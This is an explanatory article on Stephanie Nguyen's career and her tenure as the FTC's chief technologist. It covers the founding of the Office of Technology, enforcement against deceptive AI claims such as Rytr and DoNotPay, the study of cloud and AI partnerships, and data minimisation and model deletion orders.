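# Stephanie Nguyen as chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission

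## Who is Stephanie Nguyen, and what did Nguyen do before the FTC?

Stephanie T. Nguyen is a designer and technology researcher who was chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from October 2021 to January 2025, in an acting capacity for the first year. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Nguyen founded its Office of Technology, an in-house team of technical experts. At the time, the United States had no general federal privacy law or general statute on artificial intelligence. The federal government therefore relied heavily on the FTC to act against companies that misused personal data or misled people about their software, and the agency's lawyers and economists needed someone who could explain what the software did.

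Most of the FTC's authority over technology companies comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that could affect their choices, as when a company promises to keep health data private and then sends it to advertisers. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Staff investigate and make recommendations, and up to five commissioners vote on whether to sue or accept a settlement. A settlement usually results in an order that binds the company for years. Under Section 6(b) of the same act, the commissioners can also vote to compel companies to answer questions for research, without accusing them of breaking the law. The agency can also write rules, a slower process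 that involves rounds of public comment.

The chief technologist is the FTC's senior technical adviser. Some documents from 2022 and 2023 use the title "chief technology officer" for the same job. The person in this role can explain to a lawyer how an app moves data, or warn that a proposed remedy would not work in practice, but has no vote. Nguyen came to the job from user experience research, which uses interviews, observation and testing to study how people understand and use a product.

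### Design work in and around government

Nguyen's parents came to Virginia as refugees from Vietnam. Her father was the night manager of a grocery store, and the family sold furniture at flea markets at weekends, according to a profile that Harvard Kennedy School published when she graduated from the school in 2019. She earned a bachelor's degree in digital media theory and design at the University of Virginia. She also made data visualisations for large companies, built a collective for women and minorities in technology called DCFemTech, and co-founded a start-up that made apps for smart watches.

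Nguyen joined the US Digital Service (USDS) under President Obama. USDS was a White House unit, founded in 2014, that sent designers and engineers to repair federal online services. Her MIT Media Lab staff biography, *Stephanie Nguyen*, lists her as lead designer at the Departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services. Harvard Kennedy School highlights her work on a simpler interface for the system that pays doctors through Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. A later profile from Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy, also titled *Stephanie Nguyen*, adds visa processing and student aid applications. None of these biographies includes before-and-after measurements, so they show what Nguyen worked on but very little about how well it turned out.

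Nguyen also worked on two health-data projects, the million-person genome study at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the precision medicine programme at Johns Hopkins University. The MIT biography says she led user experience research and design, while the later FTC biography makes the larger claim that she designed large-scale systems to protect the privacy of genetic data. Both can be true, because the design of the screens where volunteers share health data partly determines their privacy.

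From 2017 to 2019 Nguyen studied public policy at Harvard, where she said in a school profile that she wanted to connect designers and engineers with lawyers and civil rights advocates. In April 2019 she ran a four-hour workshop in Washington where about 40 congressional staff, engineers, activists and academics worked on data privacy. She graduated a month later and joined the MIT Media Lab as a research scientist.

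### Turning privacy bills into screens

At MIT, Nguyen led a project, begun that September, on the gap between the text of privacy laws and the buttons and pop-ups through which most people encounter them. For the report *Project Let's Talk Privacy* (Chung, Jen and colleagues, 2020), Nguyen and four co-authors drew how each of three federal bills from 2019 might change an ordinary social media site, and showed the drawings to 41 people.

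Senator Josh Hawley's Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology (SMART) Act would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay, and required a pop-up at least every 30 minutes. The Online Privacy Act, from Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, would have let people see, correct and delete their data and decide how long a company could keep it, and would have created a Digital Privacy Agency to enforce the law. Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues proposed the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, under which companies would owe their users a "duty of loyalty".

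The team sketched screens on a whiteboard, turned them into clickable slides and revised them over five versions. Between January and March 2020 they interviewed lawyers, designers, engineers, advocates, policymakers, social workers and paediatricians, among others, by phone for 45 to 60 minutes each. Each interviewee read a short summary of a bill, looked at pictures that explained terms such as "infinite scroll", then clicked through the mock-up while thinking aloud. Afterwards the researchers labelled transcript passages using the interviewees' own words, grouped the labels, and met five times to agree on themes.

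People liked controls they could work themselves, such as a way to delete their data. They disliked limits imposed by the design, and called a timer on the page "restrictive". One product director thought people resent a cap even when they have set it themselves. Chung and colleagues call the popular designs active and the unpopular ones passive, but elsewhere in the same report a passive control is a setting that protects privacy by default, without the user having to do anything. The finding concerns interruptions and caps, so a legislator would be wrong to take it as evidence that people prefer menus to protective defaults.

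Interviewees also questioned the pop-up's 30-minute figure, asking who had picked it and based on what research. Vaguer bills confused people too. Many could not tell what a "duty of loyalty" would require, or what it would mean for data to be impermanent. Lawyers and policymakers saw merit in naming exact features, since that makes a rule easier to apply. But Peter Dolanjski, formerly of Mozilla, thought a ban on particular features would be hard to enforce because there would be too many ways around it. The paper recommended naming the harm and the evidence, keeping the statute general enough to outlast current technology, and putting worked examples in the legislative history. It also recommended that congressional offices sketch and test bills before publishing them, and provided a step-by-step guide.

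People liked deletion, but it was the control whose reach was least certain. One interviewee pointed out that a company can erase someone's records and still make predictions from what it learned from them. Another asked who gets to delete a photograph that a friend has posted. Chung and colleagues list both as questions for later research and do not count how many people shared the doubt. They report that the word "delete" came up 267 times in 39 transcripts, but this is weak evidence because the transcripts include the interviewers' questions and the bill summary on screen offered a right to delete. Still, the doubt was sound, and FTC orders that make companies destroy models trained on improperly obtained data address the same gap.

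Interviewees also disagreed about who should enforce this. Some welcomed a new agency with real power over companies, while a few suggested that Congress could enlarge the FTC instead.

The report makes recommendations to legislators and designers. The authors advised ordinary users only to contact their representatives, arguing that people cannot be responsible for protecting themselves from technologies they need for work, healthcare and banking. This fits a little awkwardly with their preference for active controls, since every control is one more thing for users to operate. They asked companies to offer finer choices and also to collect less data. They also favoured privacy lessons in schools, but quoted Chris Gilliard, a professor of English, who compared leaving protection to individuals with expecting everyone who eats beef to inspect the meatpacking plant.

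The study is useful as a collection of objections to the three bills, but it cannot measure public opinion, and the researchers did not claim that it could. All 41 interviewees had a university degree, 29 had a postgraduate or professional one, and many came from the researchers' own circles. Each bill could have produced many different screens, so some of the dislike of the timer may have been a reaction to that particular drawing. The interviewees reported their own privacy habits, and nobody watched them use a real platform.

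### Counting the fees on a burrito

In 2020 Nguyen joined Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, as research lead of its Digital Lab. *Collecting #Receipts*, which Consumer Reports published on 29 September 2020, compared what four food delivery apps charged and how clearly they showed it. Nguyen is one of thirteen contributors listed alphabetically, but according to her FTC biography, she led the work.

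The team compared DoorDash, Grubhub, Postmates and Uber Eats in seven cities that had recently passed rules on delivery apps. In each city they picked one Chipotle branch and one address, put the same items in the basket on all four apps, and recorded the charges at checkout, for a total of 28 orders. They used new accounts, ignored promotional discounts and set the tip by hand at 20 percent. Charges beyond food and tax added an average of 47.1 percent on Grubhub, 48.3 percent on Uber Eats, 50.9 percent on Postmates and 52.1 percent on DoorDash.

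Whether those averages contain the tip makes a large difference, and the wording shifts between "fees" and "fees + tips". Take an invented order of $10 with a 15 percent service fee, the rate three of the apps displayed, and a $2 delivery fee:

| | City with 10% sales tax | City with no sales tax |
|---|---|---|
| Food | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Tax | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Service fee (15% of food) | $1.50 | $1.50 |
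| Delivery fee | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Tip (20% of food) | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $16.50 | $15.50 |
| Added cost with tip, as a share of food and tax | 50% | 55% |
| Added cost without tip, as a share of food and tax | 32% | 35% |

Ordinary-looking charges produce percentages in the published range if the tip is included. The total could also reach 50 percent without the tip if the delivery fee in the taxed city was about $4, so the arithmetic alone can't show whether the tip was counted. The text is better evidence, because the study's highest figure, 73 percent for Uber Eats in Portland, explicitly covers fees and tips, and Consumer Reports corrected the row of averages on the day of publication to match the section where that figure appears. All the figures therefore most probably include the tip. If so, the fees alone were roughly 27 to 34 percent of food and tax, and the rest was a tip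 the researchers had set.

The table is also relevant to Portland, the only city where the added cost passed 50 percent on every app. Consumer Reports pointed to a $3 charge that Uber Eats had introduced after the city capped the commissions apps could charge restaurants. That explains why Uber Eats was so high there, but not why the other three apps, which had no such charge, were also high. Oregon has no sales tax, and the same fees are a larger percentage of the price of food alone than of food plus tax.

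Consumer Reports said the sample was not representative. Seven orders per app is a small number, and a big chain may get lower delivery fees than an independent restaurant. The five-percentage-point gap between the most expensive and cheapest apps would be about 55 cents on the hypothetical order.

The findings on design depend less on sampling, because a checkout screen either shows a charge or does not. Only Uber Eats listed every fee separately. The other apps combined fees and tax in one line, and customers had to tap a small icon to see the breakdown. Chicago had just required apps to itemise charges and disclose restaurant commissions, but Grubhub and Postmates showed no commission there, and DoorDash and Uber Eats gave only a ceiling ("up to 30%" and "up to 15%"). Consumer Reports judged those ceilings potentially non-compliant, though city officials told the team that DoorDash was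 substantially compliant. The team classed the combined lines and vague descriptions as dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the team examined screens but did not test whether customers misunderstood them.

Accounts of the study soon left out the qualifications on its numbers. In October 2020 News 12's *Ordering in?* (2020), a local news item in which Nguyen spoke about the study, reported that the apps marked up the cost of food by as much as 47 to 52 percent. In a comment to the FTC dated 18 May 2026, on a possible rule about delivery fees, Consumer Reports (2026) cited the study as showing that the four apps "charged 48-52%" on top of food and taxes. The low end should be 47, and if the figure includes the tip, the apps did not charge all of it. The same comment puts fees before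 tipping at more than 20 to 30 percent of the order in many cases, which fits the lower reading of the 2020 data.

### Health apps, car insurance and a return to USDS

Nguyen's part in the next project is easier to document, because she is the first of four named authors on its report, Nguyen, Richter and colleagues (2020). The report examined seven mental health apps. Such apps often fall outside the medical privacy law that binds doctors, so consumer protection law, which bans lying about data, applies instead. The team recorded what the Android versions transmitted, read the privacy policies, and went through the screens by hand. Nearly all the apps sent out the phone's advertising ID, a number that advertisers use to recognise a device and that the owner can reset. Two, MindDoc and Sanity & Self, sent it together with a more lasting identifier, which can make the device recognisable even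 after a reset.

The team found much the same uncertainty about data deletion in working products as the MIT interviewees had voiced about bills. Only Youper and Wysa made it clear that closing or resetting an account erased the data. The team cautioned that much of this behaviour is common across mobile apps and that its tests covered only one point in time. Nguyen (2020) then wrote to the companies to ask what protections they had and what they planned to add, requesting replies by 1 March 2021.

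For the car insurance study, Consumer Reports collected 869 online quotes from nine insurers for one hypothetical driver, changing only the driver's education and job where the insurer asked about them. Geico, Progressive and Liberty Mutual quoted more to people with less schooling, and Geico and Progressive also quoted more to people in lower-paid work. In one Minnesota postcode, Progressive quoted $748 a year for a cashier who had not finished high school and $598 for an executive with an advanced degree. These were preliminary quotes, and final prices could differ. Nguyen's FTC biography lists this study, too, among the investigations she led, but Kaveh Waddell spoke for the project when Consumer Reports (2021) announced the results. It is unclear how much Nguyen contributed, because the report names her only in an alphabetical list of 26 contributors, without giving her role.

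In 2021 Nguyen returned to USDS, now under President Biden. Civic Science Fellows' *Stephanie Nguyen*, a biography written while she was there, describes her job as helping to reunify unaccompanied migrant children at the southern border. That October she became the FTC's acting chief technologist under its chair, Lina Khan, and the appointment became permanent on 3 October 2022.

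## How did Nguyen build the Office of Technology?

When Nguyen took over from Erie Meyer as acting chief technologist in October 2021, the FTC's technologists worked in separate parts of the agency. Some were in the privacy division and a research unit of the consumer protection bureau, and others supported antitrust lawyers in the Technology Enforcement Division. Nguyen also had a small team of her own. In January 2022 it published a warning about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and in May it published a post on how companies should disclose data breaches. In December, two months after her appointment became permanent, the team presented its approach to data security at an open commission meeting.

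The commissioners then voted 4-0 to create the Office of Technology, which the FTC launched on 17 February 2023 with "dedicated staff and resources". The office would support investigations and lawsuits, advise staff and commissioners on policy and research, and follow new technologies through workshops and consultations. Nguyen put enforcement first. A lone adviser can help only a few case teams at a time, but Nguyen could now hire specialists and lend them to whichever bureau needed them. The bureaus kept their own technologists, who worked alongside the office.

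The Washington Times (2023) described the launch as a plan for "aggressive reviews of the tech sector" and reported it together with the resignation of Christine Wilson, the last Republican commissioner, who accused the agency of "continuing lawlessness". Her complaint was unrelated to the office. Before joining the FTC, Khan had argued for blocking all acquisitions by Meta, and Wilson objected that Khan did not step aside from the agency's internal review of Meta's purchase of Within, a virtual reality company. Khan and the two other Democrats replied only that they respected Wilson and wished her well. The commission had just three Democrats, so the 4-0 vote for the office must have included Wilson's.

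### The argument for technologists on staff

Nguyen made her case in an FTC launch post, *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, which starts with radio. In the early decades of broadcasting, a company called Vit-O-Net claimed that its heating pad's magnetic field could cure rheumatism, and another, Fairyfoot, promised that its plaster would end bunion pain. The FTC set up a board in the 1930s to study radio transcripts. When complaints came in, staff asked for the advertisements, a sample of the product and its formula, and consulted scientists and doctors at the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service.

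This history shows that enforcers have long needed to look inside products. It is a weaker argument for hiring experts as staff, because the FTC borrowed them in the 1930s. Nguyen wrote that the agency needed to hire because so many cases now involved software that it could no longer rely solely on finding experts case by case.

In a 2023 Marketplace radio interview, *How the FTC’s new technology office will regulate Big Tech*, Nguyen also said that the distinction between technology companies and others was losing its relevance because almost every business now has some technology in it. Later FTC work supports her point. The agency took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over facial recognition, and joined the Justice Department in a legal brief about software that landlords use to set rents. Both matters raised questions about how software worked, though pharmacies and landlords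 are not technology companies in the usual sense.

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, gave another reason in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. Critics had sometimes faulted the FTC for not fully understanding the industries it oversaw, and Narechania thought that with in-house experts it would not have to rely on the companies it was scrutinizing for information. An outside expert can provide the same independence, but only after someone at the agency notices that a case needs one.

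Nguyen's recurring example was an artificial intelligence product that does not do what its seller claims. She wrote that technologists could work out whether such a product was "oozing with snake oil". They could also examine whether automated systems for evaluating teachers affected pay and tenure.

*The Great Doing* (Nguyen, 2024), a keynote at a conference on algorithmic fairness in Rio de Janeiro, gave an older example. In 2012 Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, warned that hashing often fails to make data anonymous. Hashing turns an email address, for instance, into a string of characters that is hard to turn back into the address. But the same address hashed the same way always produces the same string, so two companies can still match their records on one person. More than a decade later, Nguyen said, the agency was still hearing the claim that hashing makes data anonymous,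 and staff published another warning in 2024. Felten's explanation was correct but did not stop companies from making the claim, which is a good argument for putting technologists on cases, where their findings can lead to a binding order.

### Hiring a dozen people

Nguyen told Popular Science that the office would hire about 12 people and roughly double the number of technologists at the FTC, which implies that the agency already had about a dozen. By 25 January 2024 she had brought in a dozen, according to the FTC (2024) transcript of her opening remarks at the agency's AI summit. That June she again put the team at "about a dozen". These figures are consistent if most of the earlier technologists stayed in the bureaus. The office seems to have reached its planned size within a year and then stopped growing.

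The recruits came from varied backgrounds. A software engineer who was also a journalist had built an iPhone version of the Tor browser, which hides a user's location and identity. A geneticist knew how to apply machine learning to health, and a privacy engineer had developed AI safeguards for children and teenagers. A mathematician had worked on debunking the advertising technology business, and a civic technologist had simplified income checks for food stamps. An investigative data journalist had reported on algorithmic discrimination and gig work. The FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025), a summary of the agency's technology work under Khan, also lists user experience researchers, Nguyen's own profession.

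Nguyen hired journalists and user researchers because she wanted staff who could do more than read code. She told Marketplace that she was looking for people who could find the key facts in dense documents and explain them to non-specialists. They also had to understand how a product harms people in everyday life and what business incentives lie behind it. A reporter who has investigated a company through its documents has already practised much of this.

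When the same interviewer asked how the government could compete with private companies for such people, Nguyen cited the mission and the chance to work on hard problems. The agency also clarified its ethics guidance for technologists so that candidates could better assess what a government job would involve.

Funding was a harder constraint. In May 2024 the FTC asked Congress for nearly 25 percent more funding for the following fiscal year. BioWorld's *US FTC meets reality on budget request amid overreach concerns* reported that David Joyce, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee that handled the request, called it "a dramatic increase" for an agency whose work worried many members of Congress and the public. Joyce objected to the agency's growth in general and did not single out the technologists.

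### From a question to an order

Most of the office's casework was part of confidential investigations, and Nguyen would not discuss particular ones. Published orders and her general descriptions still show what a technologist did over the course of a case.

The FTC gathers evidence from companies through civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, and technologists help lawyers write the questions before the company has handed over anything. Nguyen gave the example of a company that sets prices by algorithm. The agency would ask how the company develops and uses its pricing models, and would request their inputs, variables and parameters. The questions need to be specific because a company asked to "describe its algorithm" can reply with marketing material. A list of inputs shows whether a customer's postcode or browsing history can affect the price.

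When the answers arrive, technologists read the code, data and documents and explain them to the lawyers. They often need to find out where personal data goes. To do this, they can record what a page or app transmits, much as Nguyen's team at Consumer Reports had done with mental health apps. Many websites contain tracking pixels, invisible pieces of code that can report a visitor's actions to an advertising platform. Pixels were involved in the FTC's cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, two digital health companies that the agency alleged had shared users' health data with third parties for advertising.

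Next, the technologist compares the working product with the company's promises. In her keynote, Nguyen explained that tools sold as protecting privacy, such as end-to-end encryption, allow different degrees of access to data, and that not every version is fully private. The technologist determines who can read which data in the product, so that lawyers can judge whether the advertising was deceptive.

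If the case ends in a settlement or a court judgment, someone has to write down what the company must change. In her launch post, Nguyen mentions requiring login checks that resist phishing and a published schedule of how long a company will keep data. Both requirements appeared in orders from January 2023, including one against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose security failures exposed data on 2.5 million people. An order that required only a second login step would allow codes sent by text message, which a thief can trick an employee into typing into a fake website. A physical security key prevents this because it works only with the genuine site.

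The Rite Aid settlement also sets requirements specific enough for engineers to carry out and for the FTC to check. The agency alleged that the chain's facial recognition system had falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. The order bans Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also requires the company to test the accuracy of any such system before deploying it, and bars the low-quality images that make false matches more likely.

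It is much harder to tell how far the office improved the FTC's cases. Published orders do not show who drafted which clause. The Drizly order came a month before the office existed, so at most it reflects the work of Nguyen's earlier team. The agency's 2025 summary covers everything since June 2021 and does not separate the office's contribution from the lawyers'. The best account of what technologists did on cases therefore comes from Nguyen, who hired them and had an interest in showing that they were useful.

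Nguyen described the team as up against "deep-pocketed corporate incumbents", not as a neutral technical service, and she took its guiding principle, the study of how business models create incentives, from Khan. Anyone who disagreed with Khan's approach to technology companies would have had reason to distrust an office built around it. The complaint about aggressive reviews is weaker than this objection, because enforcement was the office's stated purpose.

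### Quote books

In the FTC's published work, user research was most visible in "quote books", collections of remarks by people who build, use or are affected by a technology, sorted by theme. The first came from an online roundtable in October 2023, where a dozen speakers described how generative AI was affecting creative work. The speakers included a concept artist, the editor of a science fiction magazine and the head of a voice actors' association. Staff from the office and other parts of the agency wrote a report on the discussion, with the quote book at the end, and the commissioners voted to release the report.

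The FTC explained in a post on the report that few people would watch a 96-minute recording or read a transcript of more than 40 pages. The quote book lets a policymaker go straight to a topic such as ineffective opt-outs and read workers' objections in their own words. The artist Karla Ortiz, for example, said that opting out of every AI system would be "a full-time job". The method resembles the one Nguyen's group at MIT used for its privacy interviews, except that the roundtable speakers had no mock-up to respond to and made whatever points they thought important.

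Two law professors objected to the choice of speakers. Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley argued that the FTC should have heard from a much wider range of people before publishing a report on the "creative economy", according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. Chris Sprigman of New York University counted 12 witnesses, 11 of whom appeared to be individual creators or their representatives. The twelfth spoke for open-source programmers who objected to AI training on their code, and nobody spoke for the people who develop AI. The FTC said it wanted to record the views of working people who tend to go unheard in technical and legal debates. That aim justifies inviting them, but their testimony is not a balanced account of the dispute. The FTC also acknowledged that many of the speakers' concerns lay outside its jurisdiction.

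The AI summit in January 2024 drew on a wider group, including start-up founders, researchers, advocates and a journalist. Staff turned its three panels into three more quote books, on chips and cloud computing, data and models, and consumer applications. When it introduced the second, the FTC said the aim was to listen to "people on the ground", who included venture capitalists as well as engineers. The speakers were mostly expert observers of the industry, so the books contain less about ordinary users than the office's interest in user research might suggest. A staff analysis of thousands of consumer reports about AI was a better source on those users, although it covered only people who had chosen to write in.

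### Technologists at other agencies

Nguyen's launch post cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department as precedents, and listed eight countries whose enforcers had also added technical staff. Britain's competition authority had a data and technology unit by 2019. In her view, the work available to technologists in the US government had changed. Earlier technologists at places like USDS had mainly built public services, as she had, but agencies were now recruiting technologists to investigate companies.

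Part of the FTC's role was to bring these teams together. On 25 and 26 March 2024 it hosted the first technology forum of the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities. By the FTC's count, 21 agencies attended, and officials compared their experience of hiring. The agencies had similar trouble competing with companies and universities for staff, but had organised their teams differently. Some placed technologists inside particular units, where they could get to know one kind of case well. Others kept a central team that could move people to where they were most needed. The FTC had both a central office and separate technologists in its bureaus.

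After the forum, twenty-four authorities signed the International Competition Network's joint statement, *Building Digital Capacity to Strengthen and Support Law Enforcement Agencies*. The FTC's 2025 summary calls them "24 member countries", but two are American agencies and one is the European Commission's competition department. The signatories agreed that technical expertise could make investigations faster and remedies more effective, and that agencies should draw on designers and investigative researchers as well as engineers. They set no targets for staff or spending. They also accepted that agencies could get the expertise through partnerships, for example with universities, so they did not endorse Nguyen's case for employing experts directly.

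The Office of Technology released a staff report on technical capacity at the same time. According to the FTC, the report traces how the agency adapted to new technologies over a century, then describes the office's structure and its technologists' work. A pocket guide gives the practical advice and includes a sample job description that other agencies can adapt. The guide was modest help, but useful to an agency that had never recruited a technologist.

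Several American agencies published their own plans that day. The FTC lists statements from the CFPB, the Federal Communications Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the National Labor Relations Board, California's privacy agency and the Census Bureau. Erie Meyer, by then the CFPB's chief technologist, and Rohit Chopra, its director, planned to embed more technologists across the bureau's core functions, according to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB, Federal and State Agencies Issue Statements on Tech & Enforcement* (2024). The CFPB was already one of Nguyen's precedents in 2023, so its plan is better evidence that the FTC had joined a movement than that other agencies were copying the FTC.

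## What were the priorities on AI and personal data?

From 2023 to January 2025, Nguyen's office worked mainly on false claims about AI, the few companies that supply its chips and computing power, the collection of personal data, and the use of that data to set prices. Nguyen spoke or wrote about each, and her staff published posts and reports.

### AI products that deceive

Nguyen wanted technologists to expose "snake oil", and Khan gave the legal basis for pursuing it at the agency's AI summit in January 2024. According to the FTC transcript, Khan said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Section 5 covers false claims about chatbots just as it covers false claims about magnetic heating pads, so the agency did not need a new statute to act against such claims.

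On 25 September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five actions against companies that had used AI hype to deceive people or sold AI tools that others could use for deception. One of the companies, DoNotPay, had advertised an "AI lawyer". According to the consultancy ML Strategies, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay employed no lawyers and had never tested the chatbot's work against a human lawyer's. The privacy group EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine among the other targets, all three of which the FTC accused of making false promises about earnings.

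The fifth case, against Rytr, divided the commissioners. Rytr sells a writing assistant with 43 settings for different kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one for reviews and testimonials. A subscriber typed in a few keywords or a title, chose a tone and a language, and could get up to three drafts at a time. The FTC alleged in *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that the resulting reviews would almost certainly be false, because they often contained details that the user had not supplied. It charged that Rytr had given subscribers the means to deceive and that offering the service was itself an unfair practice. Rytr settled under an order that left its other settings alone but banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

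The two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. Holyoak objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a draft. She also thought the tool had honest uses. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentioned shedding might remind the owner that their dog had been shedding more. Ferguson argued that it made no sense to treat a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. On the majority's reasoning, he wrote, makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be breaking the law too.

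The majority's answer is in the complaint, which covered only the review setting. The majority thought this setting had little or no legitimate use, and some subscribers had used it on a scale that was hard to explain innocently. Twenty-four had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Holyoak replied that the complaint did not give the period over which they did so, but this hardly matters for the heaviest users. Even someone who took three drafts every time, and used the tool from April 2021 until the FTC announced the case, would have had to request between two and three reviews a day to reach 10,000. No ordinary customer has that much to review, though an ordinary customer might generate 100 drafts.

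The pencil comparison is also weak, because a pencil does not make up the details of a review. Holyoak's point about evidence is harder to answer. The FTC had shown that misuse was likely, but not that a fake review had reached a shopper. Because Rytr settled, no judge decided whether likely misuse was enough. Consumer Reports (2024), Nguyen's former employer, told the agency that fake reviews persisted because those responsible, including platforms that made them easier to produce, faced few consequences.

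The commission made the order final on 16 December 2024, with Ferguson and Holyoak again dissenting. It set the order aside on 22 December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. They also cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tells the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* called the decision the FTC's first action under the plan. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters accused the agency of putting "tech company profits over people".

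Ferguson and Meador wrote that the FTC would continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its final order against DoNotPay, from the same sweep, as an example.

### Chips, cloud and models

When Nguyen opened the January 2024 summit, she divided AI into hardware and infrastructure, data and models, and consumer applications. She wanted to know how much competition there was in each layer, and warned that dominant firms could control "key hardware inputs". The division is useful because a company can have many rivals in one layer and depend on a single supplier in another.

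Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told the first panel that the AI supply chain became more concentrated further down. Several companies offered models, but three dominated cloud computing, the rental of computing power over the internet. One company led the design of the most advanced chips, another led their manufacture, and only one made a machine that the manufacturer needed. Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip company, counted about 5,000 venture capitalists investing in AI start-ups and only 300 in chip start-ups. He said chip founders had to tell investors that their most likely customers were among the world's largest companies and already made their own chips.

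At the same event Khan announced a 6(b) study, authorised by a vote of the commissioners, of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In each, a cloud company invests in an AI developer, rents it computing power and also builds AI models itself. The FTC ordered all five companies to provide the contracts, the reasons behind them, and information on how the deals affected matters such as product releases and oversight. It also asked for the companies' own analyses of competition, information about the market for AI inputs, and anything they had given to other governments about these subjects.

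The companies supplied information until September 2024, and Nguyen's staff wrote up the results in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums of money in the report come from public sources:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
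| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment after Amazon's latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" because much of a cloud company's investment in an AI developer returns to it as payment for cloud services. Anthropic's reported spending commitment to Google was larger than Google's reported investment. One cloud company noted internally that it was taking little risk, since it could use the equipment itself or rent it to others if the developer ran out of money.

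The confidential documents added detail on the contracts, although the public version often doesn't show which company agreed to what. The cloud companies received equity or rights to profits, a share of revenue and, in some cases, a right to be consulted. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Developers got engineering help, help reaching business customers, and discounts, some much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. In return, cloud companies gained access to technical secrets and financial data. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

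Staff identified three areas to watch:

- The cloud companies might favour their partners when chips are scarce, and the partnerships might concentrate skilled engineers in a few firms.
- Spending commitments and exclusive terms could make it expensive for a developer to change cloud provider.
- A cloud company could use what it learns about its partner to build competing products.

The evidence for the second and third is fairly direct, because the contracts include the spending commitments and the access to information. The effect on other developers is less certain. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, but chips were generally scarce then, and staff did not know whether the problem had continued. Staff had no documents from companies outside the partnerships, and wrote that analyzing the effect on competition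 was beyond the report's scope. By then, Britain's competition authority had opened and closed inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships.

Khan was less cautious, saying in the FTC announcement that the report shed light on how such deals "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Ferguson (2025) voted with Holyoak to publish the report because he thought the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, he advised readers to skip the section on risks or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of five companies could not support predictions about the industry. This is a fair limit on the report's conclusions, and one staff had already acknowledged, but it gives no reason to doubt the report's account of the contract terms.

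### Limits on data at the source

Nguyen told the summit that generative AI could magnify the ways companies "collect, use, and abuse user data", and that companies could train algorithms on highly private voice recordings and videos. One answer is data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and sharing only the personal data needed for a stated purpose, so that companies have less data to leak, sell or use to train models.

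In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of indefinitely keeping children's voice recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, and undermining parents' attempts to delete them. Suppose a child asks Alexa for a song. The device has to process the sound to answer, but Amazon does not need to keep the recording for years, so minimisation would require it to erase the recording soon after the song plays. If Amazon keeps it, engineers can use it with thousands of others to train a speech recognition model to make fewer mistakes with children's voices. Erasing the recordings after that does not undo the training, so the company still benefits from data it should not have kept. Model deletion removes that benefit by making the company destroy the model or retrain it without the recordings.

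Nguyen's interviewees at MIT had noticed this gap in the right to delete. The FTC lists five cases in which it required companies to delete models or algorithms as well as data: Alexa, Avast, Ring, Edmodo and the weight-loss app Kurbo. A companion FTC (2025) summary of its AI work leaves Alexa out of a similar list. At the summit, Samuel Levine, who ran the consumer protection bureau, promised more such orders, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Gears Up for AI Enforcement*.

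Model deletion is a strong deterrent because a model can be worth far more than a fine. It is also blunt, because a company that trained a model mostly on lawful data loses the value of that data too. The FTC may find it hard to check that no copy of the model, or model derived from it, survives.

The commissioners applied data minimisation mainly through settlements, each of which binds only the company that signs it. Some orders required a schedule for deleting data, and others restricted its sale. The General Motors order, for example, barred the company for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. In January 2025 the commission also changed its children's privacy rule, making clear that all companies covered by the rule could keep a child's personal information only as long as they needed it for the original purpose.

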